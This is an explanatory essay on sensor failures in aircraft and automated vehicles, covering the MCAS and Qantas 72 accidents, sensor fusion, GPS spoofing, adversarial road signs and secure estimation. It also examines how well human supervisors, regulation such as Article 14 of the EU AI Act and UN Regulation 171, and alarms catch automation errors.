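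Lion Air flight 610 crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018 after MCAS responded to a wrong reading from one sensor. A repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor, a replacement, which read about 21 degrees higher than the one on the other side. MCAS lowered the nose. Each time the pilots corrected the trim and released the switch, MCAS reset and, if the reading was still high, acted again five seconds later. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that investigators attributed the loss of control to a wrong single-source reading, combined with the lack of a suitable procedure or training. The two crashes killed 346 people.

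Comparing the angle-of-attack sensors would have immediately exposed the 21-degree difference between them. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to display a warning when the sensors disagreed, but the warning worked only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator.

The revised software disables MCAS when the two readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. A smaller limit would cause false alarms, because healthy sensors on opposite sides of the fuselage can differ by several degrees in some manoeuvres. The software cannot identify which sensor is wrong, but it doesn't need to because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. Two sensors with the same error would still pass the comparison, so the FAA also required limits on how MCAS can respond to a bad reading. It now acts only once each time the measured angle rises too high, and it always leaves the pilots enough control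 to raise the nose.

### Cameras alone or with radar and lidar

Companies disagree about whether automated driving needs more than one type of sensor. Tesla relies on cameras. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, presented a generation of vehicles in 2024 with 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars each. Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, also uses all three types.

Tesla's case for fewer sensors has three parts: cost, conflicting readings, and the fact that people drive mainly by sight. Cost matters more to a company that sells millions of cars than to one that runs a taxi fleet, whose vehicles earn money all day. Fewer sensors also mean fewer parts to calibrate and repair. The cost argument has weakened, though, because lidar prices have fallen from about $75,000 for an early rotating unit to a few hundred dollars for some mass-produced models.

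Elon Musk wrote in August 2025, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He argued that such conflicts make driving less safe and were the reason Waymo's cars could not use motorways. Waymo opened motorway trips to the public three months later, so the conflicts were evidently manageable. They are still a real problem, because a car that brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle will brake for the false alarms of both. If the car instead waits for both to agree, it will miss any obstacle that either sensor misses.

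Software can combine the evidence from both sensors before deciding. In the earlier braking example, a threshold midway between the two curves gave 6.7% false alarms and 6.7% misses. Adding the scores of two equally good, independent sensors would reduce both rates to 1.7%. Even a poor second sensor, with a third of the separation between its curves, would reduce both rates from 6.7% to 5.7% if engineers gave it the right weight. In principle, extra information cannot make the best possible decision worse, because the software could always ignore it. A real system can still get worse if its designers misjudge the weights, or if a network learns to depend on a sensor that later fails.

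Human drivers show that vision can be enough for ordinary driving, but present cameras and software may not match human eyes and brains, which cope well with glare and draw on a lifetime of experience. People also crash in fog, so a company that wants its cars to be safer than human drivers has a reason to add sensors that people lack. Waymo makes this argument and adds that each type of sensor can make up for weaknesses in the others. Lidar measures distance directly in darkness, radar measures speed and copes better with fog, and cameras read signs and traffic lights.

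Comparing crash rates directly would not settle the dispute, because Waymo's cars drive themselves in selected areas with detailed maps, while most Teslas have a driver who is supposed to watch the road. NHTSA's investigation covers Tesla crashes in fog, dust and glare, the conditions in which radar seems most useful, but it has not established that radar would have prevented them.

### Fusion in bad weather

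Comparing detectors on the same recordings is fairer, and the results mostly favour fusion. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, for example, a combined camera and lidar detector that had lost many of its lidar points still scored better than a camera-only detector with clean images or a lidar-only detector with similar losses.

Lidar and radar also complement each other. Software can filter out some of the false points that bad weather adds to lidar data, or learn to tolerate them. But *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) explains that such methods often reach their limit when the weather severely distorts the shapes in the data. Radar's longer waves pass through fog and light snow more easily than lidar's light. L4DR, a 2025 detector that combines the two sensors, scored up to 20% higher than lidar alone in simulated fog.

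The gain from extra sensors depends on how the software combines their data. The standard combined detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested were useless without lidar data, so a camera-only detector would have done better. A single reliability figure for each sensor may also be too crude. *RAF* (2026) points out that earlier systems with cameras, lidar and radar did not account for weather that blocks only part of a camera's view. A droplet may hide a cyclist on the left while the right half of the image stays sharp. The best weight for the camera data then varies across the scene.

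All these tests measure how well software finds objects in recordings. A car with a higher score is not necessarily safer, because it may drive faster in fog than a car whose software accounts for how little it can detect.

### Jamming and spoofing

Unlike ice or rain, an opponent can falsify sensor readings and choose the error that does the most harm. The falsified readings need not follow any distribution that engineers have measured. Satellite navigation systems such as GPS are especially vulnerable because their signals reach the ground with a power of roughly $10^{-16}$ watts, so a weak transmitter nearby can overpower them.

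Jamming overwhelms satellite navigation signals with noise, and the receiver usually loses its position, which a system can normally detect. Spoofing replaces the signals with counterfeit ones, from which the receiver calculates a believable but wrong position or time. This can mislead an aircraft's navigation, clocks and terrain warnings all at once, because they may all use the same satellite data.

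Interference has become common around conflict zones. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, recorded 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024, or about 57 a day. A separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in a single month. The first figure counts recorded events and the second estimates affected flights, so they are not comparable, but they suggest that official records miss a large share of cases.

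Ships face the same problem. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the shipping-data company Windward counted interference with about 970 ships a day in the Gulf region. Ships also broadcast their satellite-derived positions to avoid collisions, so spoofing one ship can mislead crews nearby as well as its own.

The interference can also come from a military exercise rather than an enemy. Iowa Public Radio's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026) describes a medical aircraft that crashed at night into the Capitan Mountains in New Mexico after a nearby military jamming exercise knocked out its GPS. The timing does not prove that the jamming caused the crash, but the case explains why regulators also worry about jamming outside war zones.

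The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined American defences against jamming and spoofing in 2026. *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* (Ryan, 2026) reports that GAO found the FAA does not continuously monitor for jamming of aviation communications. GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* adds that attacks on communications systems have already delayed flights and put airport safety at risk.

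The main defence is to compare satellite positions with measurements that the same transmitter cannot affect. Inertial sensors measure the vehicle's own movement, so a sudden jump in the satellite position will not match their readings. A slow falsification is harder to detect, because the inertial estimate also drifts and a filter may adjust to the false position as it would to a slow bias. Ground-based radio beacons give aircraft another check. Some receivers use several antennas to test whether the signals arrive from different parts of the sky, as genuine ones do. Since July 2025, the European system Galileo has also offered authenticated navigation data, which makes counterfeit signals easier to recognise but does not protect against jamming.

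Operators also need to know where interference occurs. *Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-phase Boeing programme that draws on a monitor in the aircraft, which records the symptoms of interference and the aircraft's location when they appeared.

### Altered scenes

An opponent can also leave the sensor alone and change what it observes. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign that people could still easily read. An image classifier misclassified it as a speed-limit sign in 84.8% of the video frames they recorded from a moving car. The camera was working properly, but the stickers exploited patterns that the classifier had learned to associate with the wrong sign. Similarly, a classifier that relies on fur texture can fail when an image is blurred.

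Commercial cars are harder to fool than research classifiers. In 2025, Wang and colleagues tested such attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks worked every time on a particular system, but success across all the systems was much lower than earlier research suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once detected, so an attack has to work continuously as the car approaches.

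Developers can train networks on altered images, though this protects mainly against the kinds of alteration used in training. They can also check the network's output against a map or another type of sensor. Lidar, for example, measures shape, which stickers do not change. But a second type of sensor is not a complete defence. In 2021, Cao and colleagues showed that a specially shaped object could escape a detector that used both camera and lidar.

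### How many falsified sensors can a system tolerate?

Control theorists call the recovery of a system's true state from partly falsified readings secure state estimation. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, analysed it for systems that follow linear equations. The opponent can replace the readings of $q$ of the $p$ sensors with any values, and the controller does not know which ones. Guaranteed recovery is possible only if

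$$q<\frac{p}{2}$$

If two of a tank's four thermometers read 20 °C and two read 30 °C, an opponent may have falsified either pair, and no calculation can determine which. With five thermometers and at most two false readings, at least three show the true temperature, so the majority reading is correct.

A sound majority is necessary but not always sufficient. If one tank has four thermometers and another has only one, the controller cannot detect a false reading from the single thermometer, even though the other four are sound. A controller can tolerate $q$ faulty sensors if and only if the remaining sensors would still determine the state after any $2q$ were removed. The number is $2q$ because two possible states might each fit the readings if a different group of $q$ sensors were faulty, and only the sensors outside both groups can distinguish between those states. Each tank in this example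 therefore needs at least three thermometers to tolerate one false reading.

The exact result also assumes that the controller has a correct model of the system, that the sensors not under attack have no noise, and that the attacker falsifies the same sensors throughout. A model can reduce the number of sensors required, because the controller can also calculate speed from position readings taken over time. Under these assumptions, Fawzi and colleagues proved that engineers can build a controller that withstands attacks by first designing an estimator that does. This result is a counterpart to the separation principle.

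*Secure State Estimation* (2015) addresses the case of noisy sensors, which all real sensors are. With noise, the controller can no longer recover the state exactly, and the opponent can hide a small falsification. The calculation can also become very large. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) describes the problem as inherently combinatorial, because the software may have to consider every group of sensors that could be false. There are 10 such groups if 2 of 5 sensors are false, and 167,960 if 9 of 20 are.

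The limit applies to the number of false readings, and a single attacker can cause several. An aircraft with three satellite receivers and one inertial system has four sources of position, but one spoofing transmitter can falsify three of them. The argument about the two pairs of thermometers also holds without an attacker. On flight 888T, ice had caused two of the three sensors to give false readings, so no voting rule that treated all three alike could have been guaranteed to identify the accurate one.

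The aircraft had another source of information in its weight calculations. One computer used the angle of attack, and another used the takeoff weight and the fuel burned. When the two results no longer matched, a cockpit display showed a message to check the weight. According to the BEA's findings, the crew did not notice the message.

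## What does a human supervisor add?

On flight 888T, the message to check the aircraft's weight could have revealed the frozen sensors, but only if a pilot had noticed it and worked out why it had appeared. The case for human supervision depends on people being able to do this kind of work. People also ask for supervision for reasons unrelated to sensors.

The technical reason for human supervision is that a person may correct the machine's errors. The legal reason is that a rule requires a person, and the moral reason is that someone must answer for the outcome. Sensor error supports only the technical reason, because the other two would apply even to a car whose sensors never erred. A law requiring a driver to watch the road would still cover that car, and if it killed someone, the family would still want a person or a company to answer for the death.

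### What a person can supply

To correct a sensor error, a person needs something the machine lacks, most obviously independent evidence. For example, a driver who looks through the windscreen sees the car ahead without relying on the radar.

A person may also know more about the situation than the automated system. The remote assistant who recognised an empty bag on the road saw only the vehicle's camera images, but knew what bags look like. A pilot who knew that workers had rinsed the aircraft of flight 888T without covering its sensors would have had a reason to suspect the sensor readings.

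Doubt about the sensor itself is harder to program. A basic Kalman filter allows for noise but not for a broken sensor. Leaving a fault out of the model amounts to giving it a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it. Engineers can add faults to the model, but only the kinds they have thought of. A person rarely treats a fault as impossible. Suppose a pilot puts the odds against a failed instrument at 10,000 to 1, then sees readings that are 100,000 times as likely from a failed instrument as from a sound one. The odds are now 10 to 1 in favour of a failure.

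A person can also make a new plan when no rule fits. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) gives the example of US Airways flight 1549. In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of the Airbus A320 soon after it left New York, and the captain had to choose between gliding to a nearby airport and landing on the Hudson River. He chose the river, and everyone aboard survived. The flight computers helped by trimming the aircraft and calculating the best gliding speed.

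### Cummings's scheme

Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, uses such cases to decide which tasks need a person. Her scheme arranges tasks by the thinking they require and extends one that the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen published in 1983.

| Behaviour | Example from flying | Cummings's assessment in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Holding altitude, heading and speed | Best candidate for automation, if the sensors are reliable |
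| Rule | Finding and following the procedure for an engine warning | Possible candidate, if the rules are well tested |
| Knowledge | Choosing between the river and an airport | Automation can help to organise and filter data |
| Expertise | Judging quickly, after experience of many different failures | People are better, with automation as a teammate |

The case for human supervision grows stronger with uncertainty, which tends to increase from the top of the table to the bottom. Uncertainty can come from the weather, people, software or sensors, so a sensor failure can turn an easy task into a hard one. Holding a steady speed is a skill-based task while the speed readings are right. When ice blocked the airspeed tubes of Air France flight 447, the pilots had to work out which instruments to believe, and Cummings writes that they lacked the knowledge and expertise to cope. Her scheme shows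 where human help would be most valuable, but the person on duty may not be able to give it.

The experimental evidence she cites is modest. In a simulated search with one operator controlling several robots, letting the operator coach the automation improved results by up to 50%. The National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018) summarises a later talk in which she described a small drone experiment. Supervisory control helped in normal conditions but could slow people down after a simulated accident, though it did no worse than manual control.

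In 2014, Cummings considered knowledge-based reasoning beyond computers "for now". She cited as a recent breakthrough in machine vision a network that was 15.8% accurate when choosing among some 20,000 object categories. She also described following a traffic officer's gestures as extremely difficult for a driverless car. In 2019, Waymo published a video of one of its cars doing this at a junction where the traffic lights had failed. Language models now write programs, diagnose faults and plan solutions to problems that nobody prepared them for, so knowledge-based reasoning is no longer limited to people.

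Automation has advanced less where the uncertainty comes from the sensors. Better reasoning cannot extract information that the readings do not contain, and recent robot models still fail often when someone moves a camera. Better reasoning can use more sources, though. On flight 888T, software that connected the weight message with the angle-of-attack readings might have found the fault that the crew missed. A human supervisor's most lasting advantage is therefore access to evidence that the machine does not have.

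### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 with 303 passengers was cruising at 37,000 feet (11,300 metres) on its way from Singapore to Perth. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, traces what happened next to one of three units that supply the flight computers with speed, altitude, angle of attack and other data. The unit began to send brief false values, or spikes. Many arose because it labelled the value of one quantity as another, so the computers could receive an altitude, for example, labelled as an angle of attack.

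The computers had a defence against spikes:

1. They compared the three angle-of-attack values and normally used the average of the first two.
2. If either of those two suddenly departed from the others, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds.
3. They then returned to the live readings. A single short spike had passed by then, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get through.

Two minutes after the false data began, the computers responded to spikes in it by pushing the nose down. The command lasted less than 2 seconds, but the pitch-down threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. The aircraft dropped 650 feet (200 metres). A second, milder pitch-down followed 2 minutes and 41 seconds later. The accident injured at least 110 passengers and nine crew members, 12 of them seriously.

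The pilots had several clues that the computers did not use. The altitude and speed displays jumped around, and alarms indicated that the aircraft was stalling and exceeding its maximum speed, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* (2025). An aircraft in steady cruise is very unlikely to be doing both. Code7700's *Case Study Qantas 72* quotes a newspaper account in which the captain, Kevin Sullivan, felt the nose drop and instinctively pulled back on the stick. The crew also knew that people were badly hurt and that the computers might push the nose down again.

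They diverted to Learmonth, a remote airfield in Western Australia. AIN (2017), an aviation news service, describes how Sullivan kept extra speed and trimmed by hand on the approach because he feared another pitch-down. He used lights beside the runway to confirm his angle of descent, a check that did not depend on the aircraft's sensors. He landed about 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

The ATSB judged the crew's response timely and appropriate. It also thought the design flaw was very unlikely to have led to anything worse, so there is little reason to think that the crew saved the aircraft. They got injured people to medical help and prepared for another failure. They could not prevent the injuries from the first pitch-down, and the false warnings were still sounding as the aircraft taxied in.

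### Lufthansa flight 1829

The crew contributed more on Lufthansa flight 1829, the A321 with two frozen angle-of-attack sensors that descended after leaving Bilbao in 2014. When the commander took over, the aircraft was descending fast enough to reach the ground in less than eight minutes. He stopped the descent, but then had to keep the stick pulled back by more than half its travel to hold the aircraft level.

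According to BFU, the crew then checked the airspeed without using the angle-of-attack sensors. At a given weight and altitude, a certain nose position and engine power produce a known speed, which pilots can look up in a handbook. The indicated speed matched, so the aircraft was flying fast enough and the computers had no good reason to lower the nose. The protection software had the frozen sensors' readings but did not make this comparison.

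The crew knew that the computers were wrong but not which unit to switch off, and the handbook had no procedure for the situation. The aircraft had automatically sent all three angle-of-attack values to technicians on the ground at 8:11 a.m., but they initially proposed switching off, if necessary, the unit with the only correct sensor. They did not identify the frozen sensors until 8:52. Seven minutes later, the crew acted on their advice and no longer had to hold the stick back. The crew spent the remaining hour getting used to the altered controls and landed safely. The aircraft had lost about 4,000 feet, but nobody was hurt.

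The crew and technicians provided an independent check, doubted the sensors and came up with a plan that was not in the handbook. They also had almost an hour to respond because the failure happened at high altitude. Flight 888T had the same kind of frozen sensors, but its crew was flying low and slowly and did not know about the ice. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, investigators also listed the crew's lack of training and experience in such test flights as a factor.

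### When a person adds little

A human supervisor can catch errors in a machine's data by checking them against another source, such as a window, another instrument or background knowledge. A supervisor who has only the machine's display will share those errors, like an operator at Three Mile Island looking at the valve lamp. If the data are sound but the software misinterprets them, as with the empty bag, a person may catch the mistake even without another source, although better software will gradually remove that advantage.

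Human senses are imprecise too. In 1951, a committee led by the psychologist Paul Fitts drew up a list of human and machine strengths, which Cummings reproduces, and it describes both humans and machines as susceptible to noise. A driver who can judge a gap of 50 metres only to within 10 cannot tell that the radar reads 3 metres short. Pilots in cloud can mistake strong acceleration for the nose rising, so they learn to trust their instruments instead of their bodies. People are much better at catching gross errors, such as a radar that shows an empty road when there is a lorry ahead.

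Even a poor observer helps catch gross errors if the observer's mistakes are independent of the machine's. Suppose a machine misses 1 hazard in 1,000 and an attentive person misses 1 in 10. If their misses are independent, both miss 1 hazard in 10,000. But if the machine's misses all happen in fog, which also hides half of those hazards from the person, both miss 1 in 2,000.

A second machine check might do the same work as a person, but faster. After flight 72, Airbus redesigned the way its computers process angle-of-attack data, and the ATSB concluded that the same type of accident would not happen again. The new software can block a false command before it moves the aircraft, which no pilot could have done. Software could also compare speed, nose position and engine power, as the Lufthansa crew did. Better hardware can also help, and a later rule published by the US Department of Transportation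 requires airlines to replace certain angle-of-attack sensors on the A320 family.

The objection is strongest when engineers know how a sensor fails and have an independent source to compare it with, and weaker for failures that nobody has foreseen. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations all failed to reveal the software flaw in Airbus's original design. The flaw is known to have affected an aircraft's path only once in more than 28 million flight hours, on Flight 72. A pilot who flies 900 hours a year for 30 years would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of encountering that failure, so training for it specifically would make little sense. But the same pilot is available to respond to thousands of other rare failures, whereas a conventional check covers only those its designers had in mind. How often people catch such failures in practice depends on how well they can keep paying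 attention.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The law can require a supervisor whether or not these objections hold. In the European Union, the main general rule is Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

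- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, human oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The article doesn't mention sensor error or require continuous monitoring in every case, so someone on call might be enough for some systems. It is stricter about identifying people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

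Article 14 does not yet apply. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Most of these obligations were originally due on 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amendment postponing them entered into force on 27 July 2026. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards.

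Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to many automated machines. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists cars, trains, drones and, since the amendment, industrial machinery in a group of products with their own safety laws. The same site's *Article 2* excludes this group from most of the Act, including Article 14. According to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XIII*, lawmakers must take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when writing later rules under several of those laws. Medical devices remain covered, though the Commission may limit specific duties where medical law already gives equal protection.

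### UN Regulation 171

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, covers level 2 systems, which steer a car and control its speed under a driver's supervision. The regulation calls these driver control assistance systems. Under the regulation, which took effect on 22 September 2024, the driver remains responsible throughout, even when the system starts a manoeuvre.

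The regulation requires the driver to stay in control because the system may not recognise some conditions around the car. According to the regulation, drivers also tend to supervise a system less closely the better it works, so the car must check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, eyes are on the road, or both. If the driver does not respond to warnings, the car must come to a complete stop. UNECE concedes that this monitoring cannot directly detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

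*New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024) describes the time limits in the draft that countries were about to vote on. A driver could look away for 5 seconds before the first warning, and the car would intensify the warning 3 seconds later. At 120 km/h, a car covers 167 metres in 5 seconds. Mütze, who works for the European Transport Safety Council, argued for a limit of 2 seconds because research links longer glances to at least double the crash risk.

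Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that the Netherlands approved Tesla's FSD (Supervised) under Regulation 171 in April 2026 but kept its safety review confidential at Tesla's request. The crashes happened in the United States, where the regulation does not apply. Two Teslas with driver assistance engaged were standing still in motorway lanes when other vehicles hit them from behind. Tesla withheld its explanation, so the public record doesn't show why the cars stopped. But stopping in a live lane is clearly not always a safe response to a problem.

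Regulators are already considering looser limits on what the car may do. In 2026, GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, adopted a draft revision that would improve driver monitoring and allow more hands-off driving. Norway's representative warned that the revision might bring these systems too close to automated driving.

### Who answers for the outcome?

The moral argument for a supervisor starts from the fact that a machine cannot answer for what it does. It cannot explain itself to a victim's family as a responsible person could, and punishing it would be pointless. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines also make it harder to blame their makers. People usually hold someone responsible only if they knew what would happen and had some control over it, and the makers of a learning system may be unable to predict its behaviour. Matthias called this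 a responsibility gap, and putting a person in charge of each machine appears to close it.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish objects that the person in charge may have little real control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Her main examples are Three Mile Island and Air France flight 447. Cummings attributes the Air France crash to pilot error, while Elish emphasises how the automation shaped the situation the pilots suddenly had to handle.

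The Uber crash in Tempe only partly supports Elish. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, although the company had made her failure more likely and more dangerous by removing the second crew member, programming the one-second delay and giving her no alert during it. But she had real control over the outcome, because she could have watched the road and braked.

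Elish's objection is strongest when a person has no usable information or no time to act, as in the first 2 seconds of the pitch-down on flight 72. It is compatible with holding someone responsible. Engineers who choose a sensor, managers who decide on staffing and companies that put a system into service can all answer for those decisions without having to watch the machine while it runs.

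## How well do people supervise automation whose sensors can fail?

A person can have the authority and the information to correct a machine and still fail to do it. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation makes such failures more likely. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to an operator, who has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. As the machine improves, the operator gets less practice and has less reason to pay attention, but the remaining failures are the difficult ones.

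### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about industrial plants. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots in one direction and then the other. These skills fade without practice, so an expert who has only monitored the automation for years may control the plant like a beginner, and usually has to take over when something is already wrong.

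Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over from a computer within seconds must act on much less information.

Supervision is also hard because a controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. In 1985, one engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power, and the autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, which hid the problem from the crew. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and dived. An alarm can reveal a hidden fault, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

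Better automation can still make a system safer overall, even if its operator becomes less attentive. Suppose a machine fails once in 100 hours and its operator catches 90% of the failures, which leaves one uncaught failure per 1,000 hours. An improved machine fails once in 10,000 hours, but its operator catches only 30% of the failures, which leaves one uncaught failure in about 14,000 hours. Assuming that the operator still catches 90% would overstate the improvement, giving one uncaught failure in 100,000 hours.

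### How attention declines

Bainbridge based her view of attention on experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who studied why wartime radar operators missed faint echoes. His participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial in one-second steps and pressed a key whenever it made a double step, which happened 12 times every half-hour. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and 26–28% in each of the next three.

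Bainbridge concluded that it is "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely abnormalities. Mackworth's figures are less extreme, since people still caught almost three-quarters of the double steps after two hours. But a double step came every two and a half minutes on average, whereas a dangerous sensor fault may come once in several years.

Boredom only partly explains why people miss automation failures. In an experiment that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. Participants caught about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. When they had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all of them. People with several tasks seem to shift their attention away from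 whatever appears to be working, which is sensible while it works but makes them more likely to miss a failure.

Results from cars are less uniform. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) says that earlier findings on how partial automation affects drivers are mixed.

The type of machine matters too. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people to monitor a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. After about ten seconds, a sound announced a hazard, and up to three other vehicles converged from any of 8 positions around the car or 14 around the drone. Participants tracked these vehicles using camera feeds, a vest that vibrated at different points to show the vehicles' positions, or both. They then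 reported what they had noticed and rated their awareness and workload.

With cameras alone, average self-rated awareness was 21.3 for the car and 16.0 for the drone. With only the vest, it was 23.7 and 21.5. Workload was higher for the drone but did not differ significantly between the displays. The vest therefore looks promising, especially for drones, but Wang and colleagues cite evidence that this awareness questionnaire is more closely related to confidence than to accurate knowledge. The trials were also short and each included a warning sound, so they could not measure how well people notice an unannounced fault after an uneventful hour.

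### Relying on automated advice

Many supervisors have a computer that helps them watch for problems. Automation bias is the tendency to follow the computer even when better information contradicts it. This bias leads supervisors to overlook problems that the computer did not report and to act on reports that are wrong.

In a 1999 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students flew a simple simulated aircraft, some with a computer that announced important events and recommended actions. The researchers told these students that the computer could be wrong but the gauges were always right. When the computer failed to announce an event, these students responded to the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the computer recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation 65% of the time.

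Professionals make the same errors. In a 1998 simulator study, every pilot who received a false engine-fire message shut the engine down, although they said in interviews that they would not do so based on such a message alone. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Experience gave only partial protection. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced.

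Such results weaken the case for a human as an independent check. In the earlier example, adding a person with independent errors reduced the share of missed hazards from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. If the person instead overlooks 41% of the events that the machine misses, as the students did, the share is about 1 in 2,400. That is lower than for the machine alone, but about four times as high as with independent errors.

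### How long a takeover takes

When a system detects a problem with its own operation, it can ask a person to take over, and how quickly the person responds then matters. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average or median takeover times from 129 studies, almost all in driving simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, reports that the overall average in that collection was 2.72 seconds. A car at 120 km/h travels 91 metres in that time.

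The individual average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, but the longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so drivers had no need to hurry. People took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They were slower if they had been holding a device or looking away from the road. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

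An average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. In the studies that reported both figures, the mean was about 12% higher than the median because a few people took much longer than the rest. If takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, a common model for such data, an average of 2.72 seconds would mean that 1 driver in 20 needs more than 5.3 seconds and 1 in 100 needs more than 7.4. Many experiments give drivers 7 seconds to take over. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) note that their meta-analysis has the same limitation, and that it measured how soon people took over, not how well.

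Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers of cars with level 2 systems, which the driver has to watch. They analysed 6,206 in which the driver was only staying in lane or following another car. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off. These drivers were evidently watching and did not wait for the system to hand over.

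The danger often kept growing for a moment after the system switched off. Wang and Zhou measured it by the time to collision, the gap to the car ahead divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of the 2,031 cases where the car was still closing on the one ahead when the system switched off, the lowest time to collision came in the five seconds after the switch rather than the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch.

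This doesn't show that the takeovers were harmful, since brakes need time to work and the gap might have shrunk further if the driver hadn't taken over. The recordings also start from takeovers, so they can't show how often a driver should have taken over but didn't.

### When most alarms are false

An alarm can direct a person's attention to the right moment, but rare dangers make even an excellent alarm unconvincing. Suppose danger is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. The detector sounds an alarm in 99% of the dangerous cases and 1% of the safe ones. In 100,000 checks:

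| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No danger | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, or about 9%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

$$P(\text{danger}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.99\times0.001}{0.99\times0.001+0.01\times0.999}\approx0.09$$

An operator who dismisses an alarm from this detector is right ten times out of eleven. Dismissing it can be the better choice if answering means dropping other important work and ignoring a real alarm is less than about ten times as bad as answering a false one. When the danger could kill someone, ignoring a real alarm is far worse than that, and every alarm is worth answering. But operators learn mostly from the alarms they have experienced, and there is a 39% chance that the first ten are all false. An operator who then ignores every alarm will be right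 999 times but will miss all 99 dangers that the detector found.

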